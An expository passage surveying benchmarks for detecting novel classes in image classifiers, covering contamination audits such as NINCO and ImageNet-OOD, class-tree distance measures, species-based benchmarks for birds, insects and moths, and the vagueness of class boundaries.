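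Some of the overlap is categorical, meaning the supposedly novel class matches a known class or belongs inside it. Places has hayfields and cornfields, while ImageNet-1K has "hay" and "corn". The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fall under ImageNet's "mushroom". SSB's classes were chosen by their distance in the WordNet tree, but its novel classes include the rainbow lorikeet even though "lorikeet" is a known class.

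Incidental overlap occurs when the class is novel but a photograph also contains a known object. A picture of a table knife often shows a plate, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and the "striped" pictures in Textures include zebras. Checking the class names won't find these cases, so somebody has to look at the images.

The audit affects how we should read Long and colleagues' results on SSB-hard. Suppose a detector scores the 41.6% of images with known objects like ordinary known images and ranks all the others as more novel. Its AUROC would be about 79%, which is 58.4% plus half of 41.6%. The best ordinary detector they tested scored 77.2%, which looks less poor by comparison. Their probe scored 96.8%, so it must also have separated many pictures of known objects from the ImageNet-1K images. It may have used distinctions finer than the labels, or differences in how people collected the images.

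### How the errors penalise better models

Bitterwolf and colleagues compare two networks on a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. ImageNet-1K has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. The stronger network, a Vision Transformer, recognises the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the benchmark counts the image as a missed novelty. A ResNet-50 predicts "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector flags the image and the benchmark counts this as a success.

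They then removed the images with known objects from their samples and tested the Vision Transformer again. On Species, the false positive rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contaminated images had made both detectors look worse and had made the gap between them look smaller. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained a known object.

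It is less clear that the flying fox should count as known. The picture does contain an orange, but a zoologist sorting photographs of bats would still call "orange" the wrong answer. The audit's rule suits a system that may name any object it finds. A rule based on the main subject would count the flying fox as novel and lower the percentages in the table, which combine categorical and incidental overlap.

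### An orangutan and an elephant seal

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement test set called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species. They researched each class and inspected every image themselves, with a network's top five predictions shown to remind them of the thousand known classes. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible or if they couldn't decide.

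Deciding which classes to allow as novel was harder. Each ImageNet class comes from a WordNet entry, which may list several keywords. The entry for orangutans has "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and "Pongo pygmaeus", but the last is the scientific name of the Bornean species alone. A Sumatran orangutan fits the everyday names but not the scientific one. NINCO excludes anything that fits even one keyword, because the known class could contain photographs of it, so the Sumatran orangutan can't count as novel.

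The northern elephant seal can count as a novel class. Its closest relative in ImageNet-1K is the sea lion, but it is not a sea lion under any of the keywords, and among other differences it lacks external ears.

A stricter reading of the class "orangutan", based on the scientific name, would make the Sumatran orangutan novel. A looser reading of "sea lion", for a classifier meant for aquarium visitors, might include the elephant seal. Both rules are defensible, and each would produce a different dataset. For the audit, Bitterwolf and colleagues used a milder rule. They ignored images that fitted only some of a class's keywords, to be fair to the older datasets.

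*A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) leaves some of these decisions to the user. Its C-OOD benchmark draws novel classes from ImageNet-21K and always excludes the hypernyms and hyponyms of known classes, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is known. It also excludes pairs that usually appear together, such as pool balls and pool tables.

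Users can choose whether lookalikes count as novel. The viceroy butterfly looks much like the monarch, a known class, except for a black line across its hindwing. All 525 networks in the study classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Galil and colleagues count viceroys as novel by default because they are a different species, but users can switch such classes off if their task doesn't need the distinction. They offer the same option for manufactured objects, such as cue balls and ping-pong balls. The images still need inspection, however, since the audit found known objects in 38.2% of the C-OOD images.

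NINCO also has many close cases. The best detector in the study, a Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, had an average false positive rate of 27.5% over the 64 classes. Its rate for Galápagos fur seals was 98%, because the network classified them as sea lions. The rate was 91% for cat-faced spiders, 84% for doughnuts, 73% for chicken quesadillas and 69% for spaghetti bolognese. ImageNet-1K has similar classes for these four, which are barn spiders, bagels, burritos and carbonara.

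The photographs contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions. A Vision Transformer trained on the finer labels of ImageNet-21K, which include "fur seal", identified 92% of the same photographs correctly and labelled only 6% as sea lions.

### How ImageNet-OOD avoids borderline classes

A different Yang and colleagues at Princeton built ImageNet-OOD to avoid arguments of this kind. They wanted images that differ from ImageNet-1K in class but otherwise look like the images in it, so they used ImageNet-21K, which was collected the same way. They began by deleting whole groups of classes.

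They removed the known classes along with all their hypernyms and hyponyms. A hyponym such as "pastry dough", which ImageNet-O treats as novel, belongs to the known class "dough". A hypernym such as "frozen dessert" may contain photographs of ice cream, another known class.

They also removed every organism, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and its links between them are incomplete. For example, cattle are herbivores, but WordNet doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore", so a program that follows its links would miss the overlap. In another step, they defined the known classes as broadly as the classifier's boundary might allow, to deal with cases like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles.

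This left 5,074 candidates. Comparing each with a thousand known classes would have meant checking about five million pairs, so the researchers looked only at "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with a known class. For "microwave", the sisters include "oven", "coffee maker" and "hot plate". That reduced the number of pairs to 13,831.

They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand, looking for pairs that people can't reliably tell apart in photographs. Violins and violas are one example, since they differ mainly in size, which is hard to judge when only one is shown. They spent another six hours on a final review, removing images that seemed mislabelled. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

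If one person did all the selection, 20 hours allows about five seconds per pair, and six hours allows less than a second per image. NINCO's makers give no comparable figure, but they looked up each class in several sources. The sister-class shortcut also assumes that classes far apart in the tree look different. But Yang and colleagues themselves note that the class "basin" in C-OOD is far from the known class "lakeside" in WordNet, yet many photographs of the two are indistinguishable.

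Removing all organisms avoids much ambiguity, but it also excludes breeds and species, where questions of granularity come up most often.

### Detectors respond more to appearance than to class

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the detectors. The known images in the first two columns of results are ordinary photographs from ImageNet-1K. Those in the last column come from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and so on. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, and ASH-B alters the features before computing a score.

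| Detector | OpenImage-O as novel | ImageNet-OOD as novel | ImageNet-OOD as novel, ImageNet-R as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

The newer detectors beat maximum softmax probability by three to six points on OpenImage-O, but their advantage almost disappears on ImageNet-OOD. Known objects can't be the main reason for the difference, because the audit found them in only 4.9% of OpenImage-O. Yang and colleagues point to OpenImage-O's different source. The dataset has more pictures that resemble textures, which ViM tends to flag, and more pictures with text, which ASH-B tends to flag.

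The last column is below 50% throughout, so these detectors usually scored a painting of a known class as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one. This might be because ImageNet-R images are farther from the training images, so the researchers compared groups of images from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD at similar distances from ImageNet-1K. They measured distance with a network trained without labels on other photographs. ViM, energy and ReAct, another newer detector, still flagged the ImageNet-R images more easily. For maximum softmax probability, the difference was not statistically significant.

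Zooming in on one photograph greatly lowered how familiar ViM rated it. In the original, the classifier recognised an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and ViM rated the picture as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in, the classifier was still 98% confident, but ViM rated the picture as more familiar than only 61.6% of those images.

They also tested detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no known classes. Detectors on these networks should do no better or worse than guessing. On ImageNet-OOD the detectors did about as well as guessing, but they consistently rated blurred photographs as novel and noisy ones as familiar.

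The small advantage of the maximum logit on ImageNet-OOD is also less useful than it looks. It was slightly worse than maximum softmax probability at separating novel images from known ones that the classifier had labelled correctly, with an AUROC of 86.3% against 86.9%. It was better when the classifier had mislabelled the known images, with 61.8% against 54.7%. A detector scores better on a benchmark for new classes when it accepts a misclassified photograph of a known class, but a user who wants to avoid mistakes would rather have that photograph flagged.

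### Which of these datasets are still in use?

The audit had some effect. When Zhang and colleagues revised OpenOOD in 2023, they put NINCO in the near group for ImageNet-1K, but they also included SSB-hard there, even though the audit had found known objects in it. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this pair, along with OpenImage-O. *COOkeD* (2025) uses OpenOOD's test sets unchanged. Papers probably keep these test sets for convenience, since a fair comparison requires testing new and old methods on the same images.

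Researchers also kept using Species and ImageNet-O after the audit. *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark for classifiers that learn new classes over time, uses both as near novelty for ImageNet. For CIFAR, the relabelled test sets from 2021 remain in use, for instance in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

The same problem also occurs in object detection, where a system must find and name each object in a picture. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports dining tables, a known category, in images that an existing benchmark treats as entirely novel. Incidental overlap is harder to excuse here than in classification, because a detection system is supposed to find the table.

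### What cleaning can't settle

Two careful people checking Places would probably agree that a hayfield contains hay. Mistakes like overlooking the hay take only time and attention to fix, and Bitterwolf and colleagues have published cleaned samples of the older datasets. But the same two people could disagree about whether a Sumatran orangutan is novel, and looking at more photographs wouldn't help, because one goes by the common name and the other by the scientific name.

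If a benchmark gives results for each class, as NINCO does, readers can see how much the choice of which classes count as novel matters. Suppose a reader accepts "sea lion" for a fur seal, "barn spider" for a cat-faced spider, "bagel" for a doughnut, "burrito" for a quesadilla and "carbonara" for spaghetti bolognese. Leaving out those five classes lowers the best detector's average false positive rate from 27.5% to 22.8%.

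## Can novelty be graded by distance in a class tree?

One could ask how novel a class is instead of whether it is novel. A class tree seems to offer an answer, because we can count the steps between a new class and the known ones. For a classifier that knows sea lions, a fur seal would then be slightly novel and a fire engine very novel. Several benchmarks sort their novel classes this way. However, two sensible ways of counting the steps can put the same classes in opposite orders.

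### Counting steps in a small tree

Suppose a tree has "entity" at the top and two branches below it, "animal" and "artifact". "Animal" contains "dog", which contains two known classes, beagle and poodle. "Artifact" directly contains six known classes, such as chair and hammer. The two novel classes are husky, which belongs under "dog", and lamp, which belongs under "lighting", a node below "artifact" with no known classes.

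Most tree measures start from the lowest common ancestor of two classes, which is the narrowest class that contains both. For the husky and the beagle it is "dog", and for the husky and the chair it is "entity". If u is a novel class, k a known one and a their lowest common ancestor, the path length between them is

d(u, k) = depth(u) + depth(k) − 2 · depth(a)

where depth counts the steps down from the top. The husky and the beagle are both at depth 3 and "dog" is at depth 2, so the path length is 2, one step up and one down. The lamp is three steps from the chair, two up and one down.

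One can also use the height of the lowest common ancestor, meaning the number of steps from it down to its deepest descendant. "Dog" has a height of 1 and "entity" a height of 3. Hop distance counts only the climb from the novel class, and takes the shortest climb that reaches an ancestor of any known class:

hop(u) = min over k of [depth(u) − depth(a)]

The husky is one hop away and the lamp is two. If all the classes at the bottom of the tree are at the same depth, as species are in a biological classification with fixed ranks, the hop distance equals the height of the nearest common ancestor and is half the shortest path length. All these measures then rank novel classes identically, though their rankings can differ in an uneven tree.

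They also treat every step as equal, so the step from "beagle" to "dog" is as long as the one from "animal" to "entity". Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, proposed weighting each class c by its information content instead:

IC(c) = −log P(c)

P(c) is the chance that a random mention in a body of text refers to c or to anything below it. Everything is an entity, so "entity" has an information content of zero, and narrower classes have more. Resnik's similarity between two classes is the information content of their lowest common ancestor. If the ten classes in the example are equally common, three in ten mentions are of dogs and seven in ten are of artifacts. With logarithms to base 2, the husky's similarity to the beagle is 1.74 and the lamp's to the chair is 0.51.

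Resnik's measure doesn't count nodes, so an empty node such as "lighting" has no effect on it. It depends on the choice of text instead. In a kennel club's magazine, where nine mentions in ten might be of dogs, the husky's similarity to the beagle would fall to 0.15 and the lamp's similarity to the chair would rise to 3.32. Jiang and Conrath's distance, which *A density compensation-based path computing model for measuring semantic similarity* (2015) sets out beside Resnik's formula, avoids this reversal by including the information content of the two classes themselves:

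IC(u) + IC(k) − 2 · IC(a)

It gives 3.17 for the husky and the beagle and 5.61 for the lamp and the chair. The magazine gives the same values, as long as the three breeds remain equally common and so do the seven artifacts. But a breed that the text seldom mentions would be farther from all the others.

### The nearest known class or all of them?

A novel class has a distance to every known class, so grading its novelty means combining these distances into one number. The grade could be, for example, the distance to the nearest known class or the sum of the distances to all known classes.

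The husky is two steps from each of the two known dogs and five from each of the six objects, for a total of 34. The lamp is three steps from each object and six from each dog, for a total of 30. So the lamp is nearer to the known classes by total distance, but the husky is nearer by distance to the closest known class.

| Measure | Husky | Lamp, with "lighting" | Lamp, without "lighting" |
|---|---|---|---|
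| Path length to nearest known class | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Path length summed over all eight | 34 | 30 | 22 |
| Hop distance | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Resnik's similarity to nearest known class | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The last column gives the results of deleting the node "lighting" and putting the lamp directly under "artifact". The lamp itself hasn't changed, but it is now as near as the husky by shortest path and much nearer by the sum.

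The sum changes so much because the path-length formula includes the novel class's depth, which the sum counts once for each of the K known classes. An empty node above the novel class therefore adds K to the sum. K is 8 here and would be 1,000 for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K.

The sum also depends on where the designer put most of the known classes. The husky has a high total because six of the eight known classes are objects. If the designer added 20 more dog breeds, the husky's total would rise to 74 and the lamp's to 150, and the husky would become the nearer of the two. Neither one's shortest path would change. The shortest path also seems a better guide to difficulty, because one close relative is enough to fool a classifier, however far away the other known classes are. For example, the fur seals in NINCO were mistaken for sea lions.

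Path length alone can't show whether a class is novel. A husky is one step from "dog", which contains it, and two from "beagle", which doesn't. A designer therefore has to remove the hypernyms and hyponyms of known classes first, as was done for C-OOD and ImageNet-OOD.

### How the Semantic Shift Benchmark sorts its classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which includes the SSB-easy and SSB-hard test sets for ImageNet. They wanted to test for new classes, not for changes in image style or quality. They took candidates from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes and calculated each candidate's summed distance, the total of its path lengths to all 1,000 known classes. They sorted the candidates by this total and picked 1,000 classes for the easy set and 1,000 for the hard one.

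Depth affects the total here too, as it did in the small tree. An unseen hound is several levels down in WordNet's dog branch, so it could get a high total and count as distant even if ImageNet-1K contained its closest relatives.

Vaze and colleagues graded novel birds by their visual attributes instead of a class tree. They used CUB, a collection of images of 200 bird species labeled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species they recorded how often every attribute occurs, and they compared two species by the cosine of the angle between these lists. They then ranked each novel species by its similarity to the most similar known species. So the benchmark grades birds by their nearest known class, but it grades ImageNet objects by their distance from all the known classes together.

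Vaze and colleagues also chose which bird species would be known. They drew a million random combinations and kept the one that gave the hardest novel species.

The aircraft classes come with a tree that runs from manufacturer to family to variant. A new variant of a known family counts as hard, and an aircraft from a new manufacturer counts as easy. For cars, the researchers compared class names. A car with the same make, model and body type as a known one but a different year counts as hard, while a different model from the same make counts as easy. They call the car groups the most troublesome to define, because cars with similar names don't always look alike.

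The table gives AUROCs for the maximum logit score. The newer results come from *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts how strongly training pulls each image towards its own class. They cover birds, aircraft and cars, and are for the strongest of the paper's four base methods.

| Novel classes | Vaze and colleagues, easy | Vaze and colleagues, hard | Bahavan and colleagues, easy | Bahavan and colleagues, hard |
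|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% | 83.0% | 71.5% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% | 86.1% | 77.1% |
| Cars | – | – | 91.0% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 72.8% | – | – |

The newer figures are lower, but the two groups pretrained their networks differently and trained them for different lengths of time, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure progress. Both columns still show a gap between easy and hard, of about 6 points for ImageNet and 8 to 12 for the others.

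The gap on ImageNet may be smaller because summed distance is a weak guide. The later audit also found known objects in both test sets, more often in the easy one, and these may have narrowed the gap too.

Before this, researchers measured the difficulty of a test by "openness", which depends only on the numbers of known and novel classes. Vaze and colleagues found that increasing the number of random novel classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The choice of novel classes matters about ten times as much as their number.

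### Why use birds instead of everyday objects?

Vaze and colleagues chose fine-grained datasets because they thought these define a class more clearly. If the training images show only Labradors and British Shorthair cats, they don't establish whether the classes are breeds or simply dogs and cats.

Training on a hundred bird species gives a classifier much better evidence of what makes a class new than training on airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks. The bird classes differ in species, while pose, lighting and sex vary within each class, so species is evidently the difference that matters. A classifier could tell the vehicles apart in many ways, including by the colour of the background, and none of these helps much in deciding whether a porcupine is a new class.

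The argument is sound but incomplete. It fits the geometry of Long and colleagues, where more known classes can add directions in which a novel class can differ. But knowing a hundred species doesn't determine how to treat a subspecies or a hybrid, so whoever wrote the labels must still supply a rule for those cases.

### Birds and insects at seven distances

In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) built iNat2021-OSR, a benchmark that grades novelty by hop distance throughout a biological classification. It uses a collection of about 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. One classifier learns 745 bird species, another learns 1,501 insect species, and all the remaining species are novel.

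| Hops | Rank shared with nearest known species | Novel species for the bird classifier | Novel species for the insect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genus | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | family | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | order | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | class (birds or insects) | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | kingdom | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | domain | 4,607 | 4,587 |

Every species is at the same depth, so an empty node can't make one of them more distant, as "lighting" did with the lamp. Lang and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch. A network pretrained on ImageNet might already have learned some of the supposedly novel animals, since 269 of ImageNet's wild animal classes could overlap with the collection.

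Detection generally improved with distance. For novel species in a known genus, groups of five networks using the maximum logit score reached an AUROC of 70.1% on birds and 78.0% on insects. Performance jumped between four and five hops. At five hops, the bird classifier was tested on species that aren't birds, and the insect classifier on species that aren't insects.

The exception was the most distant group, plants and fungi, which at seven hops were harder to detect than animals at six. Lang and colleagues suggest that the networks had in effect seen plants before, because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs. Distance in a species tree doesn't reflect which organisms appear together in photographs.

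None of the three novelty scores they compared was best at every distance. The maximum logit did best at distances of one to six hops. For the most distant species, training five networks and measuring how much their predictions disagreed worked better. A nearest-neighbour score did worst at the shortest and longest distances. A benchmark with only distant classes could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong score for detecting new species of a known genus.

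### Finer training labels help at every distance

Lang and colleagues also trained separate networks on the birds, using species, genera, families or orders as labels. The network trained on genera got an AUROC of 76.0% on birds at two hops. The one trained on families got 77.4% at three hops, and the one trained on orders got 73.2% at four. The network trained on species beat each of them.

Label granularity can affect both which birds count as novel and how easily they are detected, and this result isolates the second effect. A bird at two hops belongs to a genus absent from the training data, so it is novel whether the labels are species or genera. Finer labels made these birds easier to detect. Breed labels helped much more in the ImageNet Dogs experiment, but the two networks there learned from different images.

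Finer labels also made the networks more accurate at classifying known birds into the broader groups, and Lang and colleagues think this accuracy explains the better detection. Vaze and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC on novel ones, across several small datasets. Class balance may also have contributed. The collection has roughly equal numbers of images per species, but some orders contain many more species than others, so the classes are unbalanced when networks train on orders.

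### Training with the tree and against it

If the tree describes how species resemble each other, it might seem useful to teach it to the network. Lang and colleagues tried this by adding extra classifiers for genus, family and so on, all using the same features. Let L₀ be the error in predicting the species and L₁, L₂, … the errors at each broader level. Training with the hierarchy minimises

L₀ + L₁ + L₂ + …

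They also tried the opposite, which they call hierarchy-adversarial learning. Here the features should make species easy to predict and broader groups hard to predict:

L₀ − λ(L₁ + L₂ + …)

The extra classifiers still learn to predict the genus and family, while the rest of the network learns features that make those predictions fail. The weight λ rises from zero during training, here to 0.25.

This is meant to avoid what Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap". A new warbler has most of the features that known warblers share, so the network confidently labels it as one of them. If training discourages the network from using shared features, it has to rely on details specific to each known species, which the new warbler should not match well.

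The table gives results for single networks at one hop. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also measures how well the scores separate known and novel images.

| Training | Birds, AUROC | Birds, AUPR | Insects, AUROC | Insects, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 68.0% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| With the hierarchy | 69.3% | 65.9% | 76.6% | 74.9% |
| Against the hierarchy | 69.9% | 69.1% | 76.6% | 75.9% |

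Training against the hierarchy raised the AUROC on birds by 1.9 points, compared with 1.3 for training with it. The two methods tied on insects. The standard deviations were 0.3 to 0.5 points over five runs, so the AUROCs give little reason to prefer either method. The AUPR on birds is better evidence for training against the hierarchy, which led by more than 3 points.

The familiarity trap can't be the whole explanation either. Lang and colleagues measured the distances between the centres of known and novel species in feature space. Training against the hierarchy pushed novel species away from their closest relatives, as intended, and training with it pulled them closer. If the familiarity trap were the whole explanation, pulling them closer should have made detection worse, but the AUROC went up.

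Training against the hierarchy made distant species harder to detect, while training with it could make them easier to detect. Setting λ too high also lowered accuracy on known species, and detection eventually fell too. A designer therefore has to decide which novel species are most important to detect before choosing how to train.

Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023), in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, found a similar trade-off with aircraft. Every method they tried detected new manufacturers best, new families less well and new variants worst. Their own method trains on blends of two known images, on the theory that a new variant probably looks like a mix of two known ones. It was better than the older methods at detecting new variants but worse than one of them at detecting new manufacturers. An average over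 all the novel aircraft would have hidden the improvement.

### New moths

More recent benchmarks use species because unknown species are a real problem for biologists. More than 80% of insect species have no scientific description, and automatic cameras photograph moths at night in large numbers. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) therefore built *Open-Insect*, a benchmark of moths from northeastern North America, western Europe and Central America.

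It grades novelty by geography instead of by the number of hops in the class tree. The local novel species live in or just outside the region but are missing from the training data. The non-local ones are 4,662 moth species from Australia, and a further set contains other insects and some arachnids. Many more local species than Australian ones share a genus with a known moth, so the geographical grades partly match distance in the tree.

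Chen and colleagues tested 38 methods and found that the maximum softmax probability and methods derived from it remained hard to beat. They also provide an auxiliary set of moths, neither known nor part of the test, for methods that learn from examples of what to reject. The Central American auxiliary set has 4,000 species, compared with 636 known species.

*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far on the Central American moths. The network learns a separate boundary for each known species, using the auxiliary moths that look most like that species. CUBE-E also uses where each photograph was taken.

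| Training | Local moths | Australian moths | Other insects and arachnids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known species only | 92.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| CUBE | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| CUBE-E | 96.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

These AUROCs are far higher than those for birds at one hop, but the tests differ in more than the animals. The local moths are at a mixture of distances from the known classes, and the auxiliary species give CUBE thousands of examples of moths just outside those classes. The 99.7% on Australian moths is also partly due to geography, since a classifier for Central America can learn a good deal about a photograph from where it was taken.

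The test that is hardest to dispute uses 197 images from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. They show 133 species missing from the training data, of which 59 are probably new to science. Chen and colleagues judged these 59 by their DNA, which differs from the closest match in a reference database by more than 1.5%, a common threshold for separate species. CUBE reached an AUROC of 96.1% on these images but an AUPR of only 38.8%, because the test also includes about 18,000 images of known species, and even a small share of false alarms among them outnumbers the real discoveries. A biologist using the detector to look for new species would still have to sort through many moths from known species.

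Large general-purpose models still need a list of classes. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark of insect discovery, points out that models which match images with text choose from a limited set of names. It describes these models as biased towards that set, even though they were trained on data from the whole internet.

### What is wrong with WordNet as a ruler?

Biologists maintain the classification of birds and insects, which has fixed ranks and one parent for each group. WordNet was not designed to measure how different two photographs look, and *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) describes three problems with using it for images.

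The first is uneven detail. WordNet's branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats. Paths tend to be longer where lexicographers have added more levels, so an unfamiliar dog can look farther from its relatives than an unfamiliar cat does. Lang and colleagues give the irregular depth of ImageNet's classes as a reason not to repeat their experiment on ImageNet.

WordNet also groups things by abstract properties such as function. It puts both umbrellas and roofs under "coverings", although they look nothing alike. A tree can also separate things that look the same. "Police dog" names a job, so a tree could file it under working animals instead of dogs, far from "German shepherd", even if the two classes contained photographs of the same animal.

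Finally, WordNet isn't strictly a tree, because a class can have several parents. "Dog" is both a canine and a domestic animal. The path from "dog" to "domestic cat" has two steps through "domestic animal" and five through "carnivore". Measures based on information content also need a rule for choosing between shared ancestors. *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* uses the one with the highest information content. This is reasonable, but it makes similarity depend on which parents the lexicographers thought of.

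Whether a known class has any near classes can depend on which classes the dataset happens to include. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* calls an ImageNet class near if it lies under the direct parent of a known class. Under this rule, a can opener is near for a classifier that knows plungers, because both are hand tools. The known class "lawn mower" has no near classes, because the ImageNet classes include no other garden tool. Adding a hedge trimmer class would presumably give it one.

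### Rebuilding the tree

Santurkar and colleagues responded by editing the tree by hand. They removed nodes that weren't based on appearance, such as "covering", and gave every remaining node a single parent. They also placed classes of similar breadth, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", at the same depth, and dropped some ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere.

They then tested the rebuilt groups on crowd workers, who saw photographs from two unnamed groups and had to sort further photographs into them. Without names, the workers had to rely on what the images looked like. They did consistently better with the rebuilt groups than with groups that earlier researchers had formed directly from WordNet. They also did well when the new photographs showed subclasses, such as breeds, that weren't in the examples.

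BREEDS does almost the reverse of novelty detection. It trains a network on some breeds under the label "dog" and tests whether the network also labels other breeds "dog". In most cases, the accuracy of standard networks fell by more than 30 percentage points. The correct label for an unseen breed is "dog", however far it is in the class tree from the breeds used in training.

The rebuilt tree is better for judging visual similarity, but it still depends on decisions about how broad each class is. Putting "dog" level with "flower" treats the two as equally specific, and a botanist might disagree. An editor with a different purpose would have drawn a different tree and obtained different distances.

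### How well does distance predict difficulty?

A defender of tree distance can reply that the tree doesn't have to be right. Resnik (2011), in *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, argues that a similarity measure should be judged by how useful it is for a given task. If classes that are farther away in the tree are easier to detect, a benchmark can sort them by distance even if the tree has other faults.

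This mostly holds for large groups of classes, and the results for birds, insects and aircraft all support it. The plants at seven hops are one exception. Another is that Bahavan and colleagues got slightly better results for the hard aircraft than for the easy ones (72.5% against 71.8%) with one training method and a score based on nearest neighbours. Equal distances in different branches also needn't mean equal difficulty. At one hop, the AUROC with species labels only was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects, although the insect classifier also had more training data.

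The link is weaker for individual classes. For each of ImageNet's thousand classes, *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) ranked all the others by visual similarity, using a network's features, and by nine WordNet measures. The correlations between the visual ranking and the WordNet rankings were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The WordNet measures are therefore related to visual similarity, but they can still be wrong about many particular pairs of classes.

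*Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) gives examples of classes' nearest neighbours by appearance and by path length in the class tree. The two measures give much the same neighbours for "Egyptian cat" but very different ones for mushrooms and red wine. A football helmet is close to a soccer ball in appearance but far from it in the tree.

It is also unclear which measure of visual similarity a tree should match. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) compared five WordNet similarity measures with five visual ones and found that the two kinds were related, but the visual measures agreed with one another less than the WordNet measures did. Some researchers skip the tree and choose similar-looking species directly, as *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) does for South African and Swedish wildlife, but they then have to decide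 what counts as similar-looking.

Tree distance is therefore good enough for building easy and hard tests, but not for predicting how well a detector will do on a given class. It also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. The death cap is poisonous, but it is in the same genus as Caesar's mushroom, which people eat. For a classifier trained on Caesar's mushroom but not the death cap, the death cap has the lowest grade of novelty because it is only one hop away.

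## Do learned measures of similarity free the boundary from the label set?

People have to draw a class tree by hand, and the tree gives every photograph in a class the same distance from the known classes. A neural network trained on images and captions can give each photograph its own distance without a tree. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use such a network to measure how far an input has shifted, and they propose dropping the question of whether it is novel. The same group later proposed the Semantic Difference Space.

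### When does a heap stop being a heap?

Long and colleagues argue that OOD detection faces the sorites paradox. Taking one grain of sand from a heap seems to leave a heap, but if we apply that rule 999,999 times to a heap of a million grains, we have to call the last grain a heap. Similarly, nobody can say exactly how different an image must be from the known ones before it counts as novel. Long and colleagues would rather measure how different the image is than argue about whether it is novel.

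Some classes produce the sorites paradox. CIFAR-10's "truck" covers only big trucks, so a pickup is novel. A row of vehicles could run from a big truck to a pickup, each slightly smaller than the one before. No single step seems to turn a big truck into something else, yet the last vehicle is novel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* lists the possibility of such a series among the conditions for the paradox.

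In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) names three popular responses. The epistemic theory is that one vehicle in the row is the last big truck, but we can't find out which. Supervaluationists hold that a vehicle is definitely a big truck if it falls on the truck side of every reasonable dividing line, and that "this is a big truck" is neither true nor false of vehicles in the middle. Degree theorists hold that the sentence becomes gradually less true along the row.

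Other philosophers say the line moves with the context, which includes comparison classes and contrasting categories and may include the speaker's purposes (Hyde and Raffman, *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, 2018). A label set supplies much of this context. For instance, "truck" covers less when "pickup" is also on the list.

The proposal to measure shift is closest to a degree theory of vagueness. The NINCO dataset excludes all ambiguous images, which is closer to supervaluationism. A detector in use can't just report a degree or skip ambiguous cases, because it has to accept or flag each vehicle whichever theory is right.

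Most of the examples that Long and colleagues give are clear cases of overlap, not vague ones. They object that benchmarks treat "African bush elephant" as novel when "African elephant" is known, although the first is a kind of the second. They also note that "corn" overlaps with "food", since corn is a food, and that an "athlete" may be wearing a T-shirt, which is a known class and is visible in the photograph. The audits found the same kinds of overlap, and a definition or a second look at the photograph settles them.

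### Separating class from appearance

The measurement uses CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called its features. Training makes the features of a picture point in nearly the same direction as those of its caption, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match.

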